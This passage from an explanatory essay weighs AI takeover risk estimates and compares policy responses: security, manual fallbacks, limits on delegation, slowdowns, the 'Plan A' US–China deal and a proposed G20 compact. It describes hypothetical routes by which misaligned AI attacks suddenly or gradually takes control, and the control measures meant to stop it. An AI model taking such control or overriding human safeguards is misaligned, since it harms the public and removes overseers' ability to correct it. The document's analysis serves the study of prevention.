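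That is a good reason to distrust arguments that rest on tiny probabilities, but a 5 per cent chance isn't tiny. Even if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would justify drastic policies, possibly including an end to AI development. They mainly object that nobody has good grounds for the 1 per cent estimate.

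Precautions could also have unlikely but disastrous outcomes. If one country stops developing AI, a less careful one might build superintelligence first, and a worldwide system for controlling chips could give a few governments lasting power over everybody else. So trying to avoid the worst outcome isn't enough to decide between two plans when either could end terribly.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

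Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no basis for estimating AI risk comparable to the one scientists have for asteroids. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

Forecasters' track records aren't a reliable guide either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

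That result depends on how similar the two forecasters are. They differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then by half a percentage point on average. A forecaster who said 1 per cent when the true probability was one in a million would be much easier to detect. If the 1 per cent were right, the chance of seeing no events in 500 independent forecasts of that kind would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI takeover, so Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point still holds.

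They also argue on democratic grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that don't rely on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

One reader replied that if existential risk is so hard to estimate, it is hard to be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to work well if the risk is high. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) likewise warns against assuming that ignorance implies a low probability of doom. He examines a model in which humanity has several layers of protection and argues that, if we have no reason to favour any answer, the probability is higher than it first appears.

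A rough estimate can still be useful, because many decisions depend only on whether a risk is above some threshold. Suppose a slowdown would halve the chance of a sudden attack but sacrifice 1 per cent of what matters in each of the 100 futures, which adds up to one whole future. The slowdown is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent, because it then saves more than one future. The forecasters who say 5, 20 and 70 per cent should therefore all support it despite their disagreement, and the other two should oppose it. All five should support an equally effective precaution that sacrifices a fiftieth as much.

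### Which precautions suit which route

The ratings below are rough judgements based on how each route works.

| Precaution | Sudden attack | Late turn | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security and monitoring inside AI companies | Large benefit | Some, if it catches misaligned AI before release | Little |
| Limits on the use of AI for AI research | Large | Some | Little |
| Manual fallbacks | Some | Large | Large |
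| Varied suppliers | Little | Some, if the systems have different flaws | Little |
| Limits on delegation | Little | Large | Large |
| Slower development | Large | Depends on how people use the time | Depends on how people use the time |

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides society's defences into ways to avoid harm, defend against it and remedy it. It applies them to several dangers, including loss of control to AI decision-makers. The water company described earlier could avoid harm by forbidding its AI to change the chlorine dose beyond a fixed range, defend against it by installing valves that no software can override, and remedy it by keeping a crew that regularly practises running the plant by hand.

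These measures would also help in an ordinary outage, so they pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test of being useful even if the risk of takeover is negligible. But a company that pays for a manual crew has higher costs than one that doesn't, so it may cut the crew unless a law requires every company to keep one.

Some precautions work against each other. Using a variety of AI suppliers requires several capable developers, which gives thieves more targets and each developer more rivals to race. A single project would be easier to protect, but a flaw in its model could affect everyone.

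Slower development can also replace one route to catastrophe with another. In the invented power grid example, AI did 10 per cent of the work after one year and 80 per cent after four. If a slowdown delayed superintelligence from the first year to the fourth while the company kept delegating, the sudden attack would become a late turn, after AI had taken over most of the work. The delay helps with both routes only if people use it to make AI safer and to stay able to run things themselves.

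### Christiano's call to stop improving algorithms

Christiano's proposal of November 2026 is mainly about the early route. He told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. A better algorithm is an idea, so a thief can copy it, unlike a data centre.

Constantin says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to steal most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take at least some months and possibly a year. He admits his view is not widely held, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed to it.

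Better security would let a company that later saw its AI going wrong pause without fearing that a thief would carry on with a stolen copy. The pause would do little about dependence on AI, because companies could keep selling the models they already have. Better security also wouldn't make a misaligned AI safe. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

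### Plan A

Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose a much longer delay. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario they offer as a recommendation, the United States and China put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo named four principles behind this "Plan A":

- Buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion while allowing steady progress.
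- Make AI companies publish how they train their systems.
- Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up.
- Keep progress reversible by destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal collapses.

The second principle is compatible with Christiano's advice to guard research secrets, though it seems to contradict it, as long as a deal between rivals comes first. A company that published its methods before any deal would help its rivals race. Theft matters much less once rivals have agreed to limits and can check on each other.

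In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would check each other by tracing an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, partly through manufacturers' sales records, and moving them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspection doesn't settle what each country gets. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like its plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does, but considers every alternative worse.

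A forum critic feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspecting data centres could not stop. The critic wanted penalties for sharing such research. One of the plan's authors was open to this if it had enough political support, but thought restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Plan A protects much better against a sudden attack than against dependence on AI. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Destroying the new data centres by then could wreck the economy that supports everyone else, so the fourth principle becomes harder to carry out each year. *Plan A by AI 2040* also describes a long-term aim of handing control, perhaps in 2040, to AI that people have good reason to trust. Unless people could take that control back, the plan would itself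 end in a permanent loss of control.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
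- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails would help most against a sudden attack, since outsiders now learn about trouble inside AI companies late or not at all. The first applies to every route, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. People can also step in only if the service can run without its AI, but none of the four guardrails requires manual fallbacks or limits on delegation.

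Burnham's government also plans a domestic law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which comes closer to dealing with dependence. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and outside IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures should make it harder to break in. They would help less with an AI that a water company had installed itself, unless regulators also made the company prove its staff could run the plant without the AI.
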